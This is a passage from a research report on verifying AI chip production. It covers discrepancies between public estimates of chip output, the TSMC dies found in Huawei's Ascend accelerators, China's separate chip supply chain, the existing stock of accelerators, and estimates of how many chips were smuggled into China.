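Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's quarterly estimates of 3 nm wafers differ by 4 to 13 percent, which suggests roughly how precise a comparison of counts between production steps would be if it used only public information. For all of 2025, Epoch estimated about 1.28 million wafers and SemiAnalysis about 1.19 million.

In the worked example, a discrepancy of 4 to 13 percent would be 20,000 to 65,000 wafers, which could supply dies for 420,000 to 1.4 million accelerators. Epoch suspects that part of its error comes from assuming a price of $20,000 for every 3 nm wafer, when prices vary by customer and process version. Better assumptions might narrow the range, but outside estimates are far less precise than a balance requires.

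Some estimates agree more closely. Epoch estimated that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. But Epoch put AMD's share of the world's HBM spending in 2025 at 7 percent, while TrendForce put it at 10 percent, a difference of about $1 billion in a $35 billion market.

The "Other" category in Epoch's HBM data, which covers supply that Epoch can't assign to the four designers, is a rough public version of a material balance. In the last quarter of 2024, it was about $2.65 billion of a $7.5 billion market, or 36 percent. Epoch links this to Chinese companies' stockpiling before the US export control took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December, which would account for $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of the "Other" supply. In the next quarter, "Other" fell to 15 percent of the market.

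The percentage calculated from public data would not have been enough to recognize the stockpiling. The four designers used only 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, so "Other" was already about a third of the supply before the rush. It rose in dollars because the whole market grew. Reports of stockpiling explained the number, and Epoch published its analysis more than a year after the shipments. Inspectors with access to the companies could also have distinguished the real buyers in "Other" from idle capacity and errors.

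### What serial numbers would add

If the foundry and the memory makers numbered every part they shipped, inspectors could use the packaging plant's record of what went into each accelerator to match individual parts instead of totals. If 400,000 dies were missing, inspectors would know which ones, when the foundry shipped them and to whom. Delays would no longer distort the balance, because a die shipped in December and packaged in February would have the same number in both records.

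*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry of this kind that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction. The paper compares the registry to nuclear material accountancy and rates such registries as feasible in the near term.

Inspectors could detect diversion by tracing only a random sample of parts. In the example, the 400,000 diverted dies are 1.9 percent of the 21 million shipped. If inspectors drew about 160 die numbers at random from the foundry's list and asked to see each die in stock, in the scrap store or in an accelerator, they would have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one that nobody could show them. To detect a diversion of one die in a thousand with the same confidence, they would need to trace about 3,000. Random tracing can therefore detect much smaller diversions than comparing totals with errors of 1 percent, though inspectors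 would have to visit data centres to see some of the dies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that random audits would probably be enough, since a large training run needs so many chips. The paper would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each company a reason to check the next one before handing over any chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that chip registries could become symbolic without regular checks.

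A foundry could give an undeclared die the same identifying number as a declared one, and inspectors would find the duplicate only if both dies turned up. Numbers that a chip can authenticate cryptographically would be harder to copy, but inspectors would still have to trust the foundry or designer that installs the secret keys.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

In the best-documented diversion of accelerator dies, the foundry knew how many it had made. It was wrong about who would use them.

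Huawei is on the US Entity List, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020. Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, later ordered dies from TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die that matched Sophgo's. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of this design and that most had probably reached Huawei. He said TSMC should not have made the chip for a company based in China because it was evidently designed for AI.

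TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. The following month the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nm or newer that could be used for AI. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the department added it to the Entity List in January 2025. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The House Select Committee on China reported in 2026 that TSMC had also cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

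*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of dies at more than 2.9 million, while sources cited by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put it at over 2 million, according to TrendForce. Huawei stored many of these dies and packaged them over the next two years.

Huawei also needed foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, and that Samsung's Chinese customers passed them on to Huawei. Samsung shipped most of them before the US control on HBM took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights took apart several samples of the newer Ascend 910C a year after the first discovery and again found TSMC dies, along with Samsung and SK Hynix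 components and an older type of HBM.

The 910C has two dies and eight stacks, like the accelerator in the worked example. Patel and colleagues estimate stockpiles of 2.9 million dies, enough for 1.45 million accelerators, and 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million. The two totals are close, as expected for parts collected for the same product, but both estimates come from the same analysts.

#### Which comparison would have caught it

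Comparing the dies TSMC delivered with those packaged, in stock or scrapped would have caught the diversion, if someone had been responsible for doing it. A count at the foundry alone would have missed it, since TSMC could have reported every die correctly under Sophgo's name. Sophgo's first dies should have reached a declared packaging plant within a few weeks and come out as finished products about two months later. Within three months of the first delivery, inspectors could have asked to see the packages, stock or scrap. If Sophgo had nothing to show, they could have told TSMC to stop supplying it.

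TSMC's shipment dates are not public. If it shipped the dies evenly over two years, it would have shipped about 360,000, an eighth of the total, in the first three months. The teardown that exposed the scheme came after TSMC had made nearly all the dies.

If Sophgo had instead shown false packaging records, inspectors could have checked them against memory supply. Each die of this design uses four HBM stacks, so 2.9 million dies would have needed 11.6 million stacks, and Sophgo would have had to explain where it got them. Samsung's sales records would have listed the real buyers. Inspectors could have made this comparison only later than the die balance, because Samsung did not ship about 7 million of its stacks until December 2024, two months after the teardown.

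Both comparisons assume that somebody could inspect packaging plants and buyers in China, which the United States could not do. Without an agreement that included China, TSMC could still have refused to send more dies until it had proof of what happened to the earlier ones, and treated missing proof as a sign of possible diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a partial step in this direction with its January 2025 foundry rule, whose quarterly reports could supply one of the two die counts to be compared.

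Someone also has to read and compare the reports. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked the bureau for all quarterly reports filed since May 2025 and doubted that it was still enforcing the licence requirement behind the rule. The Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the bureau to confirm that the rule still applied (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

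### Ways to keep the balance at zero

#### One company running two steps

A balance is most useful when different companies keep the two sets of records. TSMC both makes the dies and does the packaging for most high-end accelerators, so the die balance for those chips compares one TSMC record with another. The HBM balance still compares records from different companies, because the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Dies that TSMC sends to ASE, Amkor or Intel for packaging would be easier to check, so an agreement could start with those.

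Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and also packages chips. If it made an accelerator entirely in-house, no other company would have a record of the main parts. Inspectors would have to rely on the designer's orders and payments, deliveries of blank wafers and the scanners' exposure counts. They should also spend more time on site at such a company, since they can confirm less from its paperwork.

#### False scrap

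A plant can hide good parts by recording them as scrap. Inspectors can check for this at the packaging plant by retesting the scrap, as described for the foundry. If a plant made 10 million packages and listed 400,000 as failed, but half of those actually worked, inspectors who tested five of the listed failures at random would find at least one working package 97 percent of the time. Plants should destroy failed packages only under supervision, because inspectors can't retest packages that a plant claims to have already crushed.

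Replacing the missing packages with fakes would be costly, because real failures are scarce and each contains two dies and eight memory stacks.

#### Collusion

To hide 200,000 complete accelerators without leaving a gap between their counts, the foundry, at least one memory maker and a packager would all have to falsify their records by matching amounts and hide the payments. Today the companies are in several countries and compete with one another, and each participant adds employees who might talk. A government with authority over all the steps could order such a scheme much more easily. Inspectors would then need evidence that didn't come from the companies, such as electricity use, equipment purchases and teardowns of chips found on the market.

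#### Undeclared factories

A worse weakness of nuclear safeguards was that inspectors long concentrated on the sites governments had declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although governments discovered or abandoned every weapon programme involved before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close to building one while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA then gained stronger powers to investigate suspect sites, often using tips from intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system, but only a few governments are known to have tested it.

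For now, the same weakness would matter less for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier accelerators would be too large and complex to build covertly. It would also need HBM, and inspectors could look for stacks missing from the declared supply. A secret packaging plant is more plausible, but if its dies and HBM stacks came from declared factories, their removal would leave gaps in the two balances.

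## China's separate supply chain

An accelerator whose dies, memory and packaging all come from Chinese plants would not appear in the records of TSMC, SK Hynix or Amkor, even as a discrepancy. China is building such a supply chain, mainly around Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company that designs the Ascend accelerators. Cambricon and other Chinese designers depend on the same suppliers.

### How many accelerators China makes

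Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because some count dies and others count finished chips, and its newer chips each contain two logic dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including dies already in stock. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million finished chips. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could make far fewer in 2026 if it had only Chinese memory.

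| Year | Ascend chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | Reported figure that Patel and colleagues reject |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Patel and colleagues, with Chinese memory only |
| 2026 | About 800,000 | 1.6 million dies, at two per chip |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is only 6 percent. Huawei's output is growing, but it may be shrinking relative to Nvidia's. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027.

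### Logic dies without EUV

SMIC is China's only foundry with a 7 nm-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). It has no EUV scanners, so it uses immersion scanners and multiple patterning. In one common version, the factory prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the line, leaving the film from each side as two lines. Repeating the process gives four. An immersion scanner that prints 43 nm features can reach about 11 nm this way. The Chinese memory maker CXMT reports a similar 11.95 nm for its newest ordinary memory.

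The extra steps slow production. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes, according to Tom's Hardware. If SMIC started enough wafers for 100,000 chips a month, about 800,000 chips would be in progress at any time. If it then halted wafer starts, about eight months of output would still be to come.

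SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before 2030.

Huawei has responded to SMIC's low yields by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². If SMIC had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 14 percent of the larger dies and 30 percent of the smaller ones would have no defects.

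### Whether memory or wafers limit output

Epoch AI and Patel et al. identify HBM as the limit on Huawei's output. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC a more immediate constraint than design skill on China's effort to replace Nvidia.

SMIC seems to have enough wafers for Huawei's present output. Patel and colleagues forecast that it could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². At a 30 percent yield, 1.5 million two-die chips a year would need about 5,800 wafers a month, or a tenth of that capacity. At half that yield, they would need a fifth. Huawei is short of memory, but SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors, so a company without Huawei's influence could well be short of wafers. SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity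 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, but that figure covers all its processes, including much older ones, so it doesn't show whether advanced wafers are scarce.

The evidence for a memory shortage is more direct. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*, which relays Reuters reporting, describes Chinese designers buying HBM on the grey market, often for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Huawei raised the price of its upcoming 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in under two months. In its 2025 trade negotiations with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, not for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

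Huawei also designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, to work around the shortage. It accounts for 750,000 of the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch thinks the chip's memory resembles the LPDDR used in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own type of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) also describes it as HBM. Inspectors could settle whether it is HBM with the American bandwidth-density test, but they would need a sample.

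#### The stockpile

China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly before the American control took full effect. Patel and colleagues' estimates of Huawei's shipments imply that its 2024 and 2025 chips used roughly 7.9 million stacks, if the 2024 chips were all single-die 910Bs with four stacks each. Epoch AI thinks the remaining stockpile, together with HBM smuggled in 2025, could supply 430,000 more 910Cs, which would use another 3.4 million stacks. That would leave roughly 1.7 million, enough for about 210,000 more 910Cs.

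Other Chinese designers may have used those stacks, packaging failures may have destroyed some, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Only the buyers' records could show which. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026. Much of that stockpile is HBM2E, an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT.

#### CXMT and Chinese HBM

CXMT would have to replace those stacks. It runs three memory factories, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, each with capacity for about 100,000 wafers a month. It does not yet make HBM in volume, but it has sent samples of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell, to Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reports yields of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since 2024, with no confirmed production.

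A CXMT plant for packaging HBM in Shanghai is due by the end of 2026 and is planned to handle about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is one stack, the plant could supply enough HBM for only 45,000 accelerators a year, at eight stacks each. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could supply many times more.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

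### Packaging

The Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are adding equipment to stack memory dies and form the vertical connections through them. In Korea the memory makers do this work themselves, so inspectors in China would have to track HBM through more companies.

Packaging will matter more as Huawei's chips grow. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20 percent. Without other design improvements, each chip would therefore need about 3.3 times as much silicon (4 ÷ 1.2), in larger dies or more dies per package. Wafers could then limit output even if CXMT solved the memory shortage.

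### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun to produce its own immersion scanners for limited commercial use, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main lithography company, says its simpler dry scanners, which have no film of water under the lens, have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories (*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-owned newspaper Global Times).

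China's EUV work is much further from production. Press reports in December 2025 said a complete prototype scanner in a Shenzhen laboratory had produced EUV light but no working chips. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype light source but did not switch it on. The company claims the source produces more than 15 watts of EUV light. ASML's mass-production scanners have used sources of about 250 watts since 2018.

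The real gap between Langdao and ASML is probably larger. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* infers that Langdao measured the light where the laser creates it, while ASML measures the light that reaches the scanner's optics. The published numbers fit this, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2 percent of its energy into EUV light produces 20 watts before any losses.

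Langdao expects to need three to five years to commercialize the source, which is only one part of a scanner. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. That motive is a reason to discount them, though China could also keep its most important progress secret.

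### Why counts abroad miss these chips

Inspectors in Taiwan could count the dies TSMC makes, but they would have no count of SMIC's. Inspectors in Korea could detect HBM being diverted to Huawei, but not the stacks CXMT makes. Dutch records show which Chinese factories received ASML's immersion scanners, but not what the factories make with them. The uncounted output would be large. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, enough to fill 55,000 clusters of the size at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

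An agreement that included China would therefore need inspectors at SMIC, CXMT, the packaging companies and any factory Huawei controls. Having American officials at SMIC would raise the same objections about trade secrets as having Chinese officials at TSMC. This may help negotiators, because each government could make access to its factories conditional on access to the other's.

China's records would be harder to trust than those elsewhere. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei wants to own its logic, memory and packaging plants, and Beijing has authority over every Chinese supplier. Inspectors could therefore rely much less on comparing one company's count with another's.

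### Which Chinese step to count

The same four tests give a different order in China.

| Step | AI-specificity | Facilities | What outsiders can see | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Low | Many factories | ASML's deliveries, but few Chinese ones | Chinese immersion scanners, in small numbers |
| 7 nm-class wafers | Probably low, but rising | SMIC, and perhaps Huawei's own factories | Estimates of capacity | Dies obtained abroad through front companies |
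| HBM | High | CXMT, and perhaps XMC | Press reports and samples | Smuggled HBM, or phone-type memory |
| Packaging | High for large accelerators | Several companies | Very little | Other Chinese packagers |
| Designers | High | Huawei, Cambricon and at least a dozen others | Some accounts and product launches | New designers |

A count of HBM would miss half of Huawei's 2026 chips if Epoch AI is right about the 950PR. A count at packaging would include them, but several companies do that work. Fabrication is the most concentrated step, because nearly every new Chinese accelerator needs a 7 nm-class die from SMIC. A count in China should therefore begin with the number of wafers SMIC starts for each mask set and use the packagers' records as a check. Outside China, the packaging plant is the better starting point.

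Low yields are the main drawback. To deliver 3 million good dies at a yield of 30 percent, SMIC would have to print 10 million and reject 7 million. If only 1 percent of the dies counted as rejects actually worked, those 70,000 dies would be enough for 35,000 accelerators with two dies each.

HBM is a tighter constraint than accelerator wafers today, but capping it alone would push Huawei towards more chips like the 950PR. A Chinese cap would therefore need to limit both.

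### What outsiders can infer without access

Equipment purchases give the earliest warning. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The total is uncertain because some purchases go through front companies. Foreign sales records will also become weaker evidence as China buys more of its own machines. Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market to rise from 28 percent in 2026 to 52 percent in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Foreign sales records would then cover less than half of the market.

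New factories are easy to see in satellite images, but the images don't show who owns them or what they make. Two factories dedicated to Huawei have unclear ownership and could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Most published capacity figures for Chinese memory plants rely on anonymous sources.

Company accounts vary in how useful they are for counting accelerators. TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation. SMIC's results, as The Standard summarizes them, divide revenue by region and by uses such as consumer electronics and smartphones, with no separate line for accelerators. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, although the company is reportedly sending out HBM samples. Huawei is not publicly traded and doesn't name the maker of its HBM.

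Teardowns can show who made a chip's parts, as they did for the TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators, but not how many chips exist. Large orders help in estimating that number. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so satellite images of one site could test a large part of the estimate.

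Together these methods give a rough total. Estimates with intervals as wide as Epoch AI's for chip sales are precise enough to show that China is far behind Nvidia, but not to enforce a quota.

A completely secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Scher and Thiergart judge that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult, and think whistleblowers might be enough to expose one. Koopmanschap and Barten write that secret factories become more feasible if an agreement has to cover less advanced chips, because those need smaller and simpler plants. They suggest also tracking chipmaking equipment. In China, that would have to include immersion scanners.

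### Whether export controls delay the second chain or speed it up

Patel and colleagues argue that export controls have worked. They estimate that with enough HBM to use all the advanced dies China could make, Huawei could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Their forecast underestimated Huawei, because they dismissed phone-type memory as unsuitable for leading models and Huawei has since built a chip that seems to use it. But their estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM alone could support is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. On this view, the controls keep most of the world's accelerator production in factories that foreign inspectors could reach. Barnett wants to keep production concentrated for the same reason.

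The opposing view is that export controls create the demand for Chinese alternatives. According to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that Chinese customers have little incentive to develop their own machines while they can buy ASML's. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that ASML's finance chief says a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but independent research partly supports it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that export controls have seldom stopped technology from spreading in the long run. If China ends up with its own scanners, memory and foundries, foreign governments will lose their leverage and most of the records that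 now let them estimate its output.

The disagreement is about what China would do without the controls. Observers quoted by Global Times call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the rules would not bring China back into a shared supply chain. Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s in 2026 supports their view. The controls have probably sped up the shift, but removing them now would probably not stop it.

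Controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment also affect a count differently. An H200 sold to China comes from TSMC, so inspectors in Taiwan could count it, and it may replace an Ascend they could not count. A scanner sold to SMIC can print uncounted dies for decades. A government that cared only about counting would therefore sell the chips and withhold the machines, much as the MIRI draft would among its members. But every H200 would add to China's computing power, which the present American controls are meant to limit.

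## Chips already made and chips that go astray after sale

Even if inspectors counted every accelerator made from the first day of an agreement, in China as well as Taiwan, they could still miss all the chips that companies already owned. They could also lose track of new chips after the first sale. A tight limit on production makes both problems worse, because each missing chip is a larger share of the total.

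### The installed stock and its owners

By the end of 2025, companies had sold accelerators with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in use, because buyers need a quarter or two to install new hardware. The other 4 to 8 million were presumably in warehouses, at server makers or in unfinished data centres. The 20 million excludes chips that designers had not yet sold, such as the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the time.

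Some accounts treat Epoch's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents as a count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten give 20.2 million chips, and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that puts about 20 million in the world's data centres. Both figures come from Epoch. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 20 million is the wrong number of physical chips for an inspector to look for.

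The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year came to about 13.3 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of the year (20 + 2.5 × 13.3). Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a similar rise in computing capacity, 2.6-fold over a year.

The latest breakdown by owner, from Epoch AI, puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

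| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 7 million |
| Google | about 5 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in AI | 0.85 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million |

The first five rows total 15.7 million, the number Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced to an owner. Seven American companies could therefore account for 78 percent of the stock by opening their asset registers. "Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms building data centres for national AI programmes, Tesla, and unidentified owners.

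Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has identified sites that hold about 15 percent of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents, though it looked only for large data centres it could confirm from public sources. Customs records show roughly how the chips are divided by country. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

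A chip's owner and its user can also be different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, but both rent nearly all of them. Inspectors would have to ask the cloud company where a chip is and the AI developer what the chip is doing.

### How a cap raises the share of old chips

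According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. The total stock of computing capacity grew faster in 2025, doubling in about 7.6 months, and is projected to double in about 8.5 months in 2026. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so nine months is a reasonable doubling time for the next few years. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

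Suppose the stock doubles every T months and nobody limits production. After t months, chips made before the agreement make up this share of all chips:

share = 2^(−t/T)

With T = 9, that is 25 percent after 18 months.

Now suppose the agreement freezes yearly output at the previous year's total. At a nine-month doubling time, chips from that year make up 60 percent of the stock on the first day (1 − 2^(−12/9)). Each further year adds the same amount, so after 18 months the old chips' share is

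1 ÷ (1 + 0.60 × 1.5) ≈ 53%

The wording of the freeze matters because factories produce more at the end of a year of growth than on average during it. Freezing production at its rate on the day the agreement began would let factories add 92 percent of the original stock each year, and the old chips would make up only 42 percent of the total after 18 months.

| Limit on new chips | Old chips' share after 18 months | After 36 months |
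|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6% |
| Frozen at the rate on the first day | 42% | 27% |
| Frozen at the previous year's total | 53% | 36% |
| Half the previous year's total | 69% | 53% |
| No new chips | 100% | 100% |

These shares assume that no chip wears out. The share under a freeze at the previous year's total depends little on the doubling time. It is 49 percent if the stock had been doubling every seven months and 57 percent if every twelve. Without a limit, the share ranges from 17 to 35 percent over the same doubling times.

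If inspectors missed 5 percent of a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, about 2.7 million would be outside their control. Those chips would make up little more than 1 percent of the world's computing capacity after 18 months of unlimited growth, but still 5 percent under a halt. Finding old chips therefore matters much more to a government that wants a halt than to one that only wants to count the accelerators factories are making.

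### How long chips last

Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator's working life is probably three to six years. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, about 33 million come from 2026 sales, 13 million from 2025, 5 million from 2024 and less than 2 million from earlier years.

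A stock of mostly new chips shrinks slowly at first. The table shows how much of it would be left if production stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted the same number of years.

| Working life | Left at end of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 88% | 62% | 0% |
| 5 years | 97% | 88% | 62% |
| 6 years | almost 100% | 97% | 88% |

Real chips would not all fail on schedule, so the decline would be more gradual. The longer chip lifetimes are probably more realistic for a halt, because owners often retire working chips to make room for newer ones that do more with the same electricity and space, and under a halt there would be no newer ones to buy. Demand already affects retirement. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave scrapped about half of its small, mixed collection of 2022 GPUs during 2023, but that it will retire nothing in 2026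 because customers still want the older generations.

Owners could make their existing chips last longer by running them below full power and reusing parts from failed servers. Some might report working chips as broken and sell them, which the MIRI draft's rule on broken accelerators is meant to prevent.

### Rebuilding a count of past production

Inspectors could compare the records of foundries, packagers and designers for past years, as they would for new production, instead of relying on estimates like Epoch's. The records would need to go back only about six years, because few older chips would still be in use.

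Outsiders can already estimate one owner's stock fairly well when that owner publishes enough data. CoreWeave reported having 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024, along with its data centres' electrical capacity. For 2025 it reported only the capacity. Epoch estimated that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. It divided each quarter's new capacity by the power needed per GPU of each generation, including the GPU's share of the server's power.

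Epoch then checked the result in two ways. At typical rental prices, that many GPUs would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. Epoch also applied the ratio of computing capacity to power at a large OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, and got 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6 percent below the first estimate.

Estimates for other owners are much rougher. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs that year. Late in the year, the research firm Omdia estimated Meta had bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips. Meta never confirmed a final number, so outsiders don't know which figure was closer. Epoch gets much of its data by dividing Nvidia's revenue among buyers using analysts' estimates, and about a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity has no detailed breakdown.

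An agreement could close most of this gap by requiring every owner to declare its accelerators by serial number on the same date. Inspectors would subtract the declared chips from the production list, and the last recorded buyer of each remaining chip would have to explain whether it was destroyed, lost or hidden. Chips in transit would cause the most trouble. If a one-quarter delay put about 4 million H100-equivalents in transit at the end of 2025, the same delay with 2.5 times the sales would put about 10 million in transit a year later.

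### Smuggled accelerators

The best evidence on how accelerators disappear after sale comes from American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

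Epoch combined two estimates. One starts from known cases of chips leaving legitimate channels. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that figure to account for chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The result depends most on the share of cases detected. If all 300,000 chips reached China and were 80 percent of the true total, the total would be 375,000. If they were 10 percent, it would be 3 million. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, and this method gives about 530,000.

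The other estimate starts from the Chinese black market. Journalists found dozens of sellers in 2024, so Epoch multiplied a plausible number of sellers that year (38 to 150) by a plausible annual volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch's. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch's 169,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Zakaria started from the think tank's figure and Epoch's market model uses the think tank's assumptions about sellers.

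Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the known volume. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they say $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. They also say the front company couldn't have stored or used most of what it ordered.

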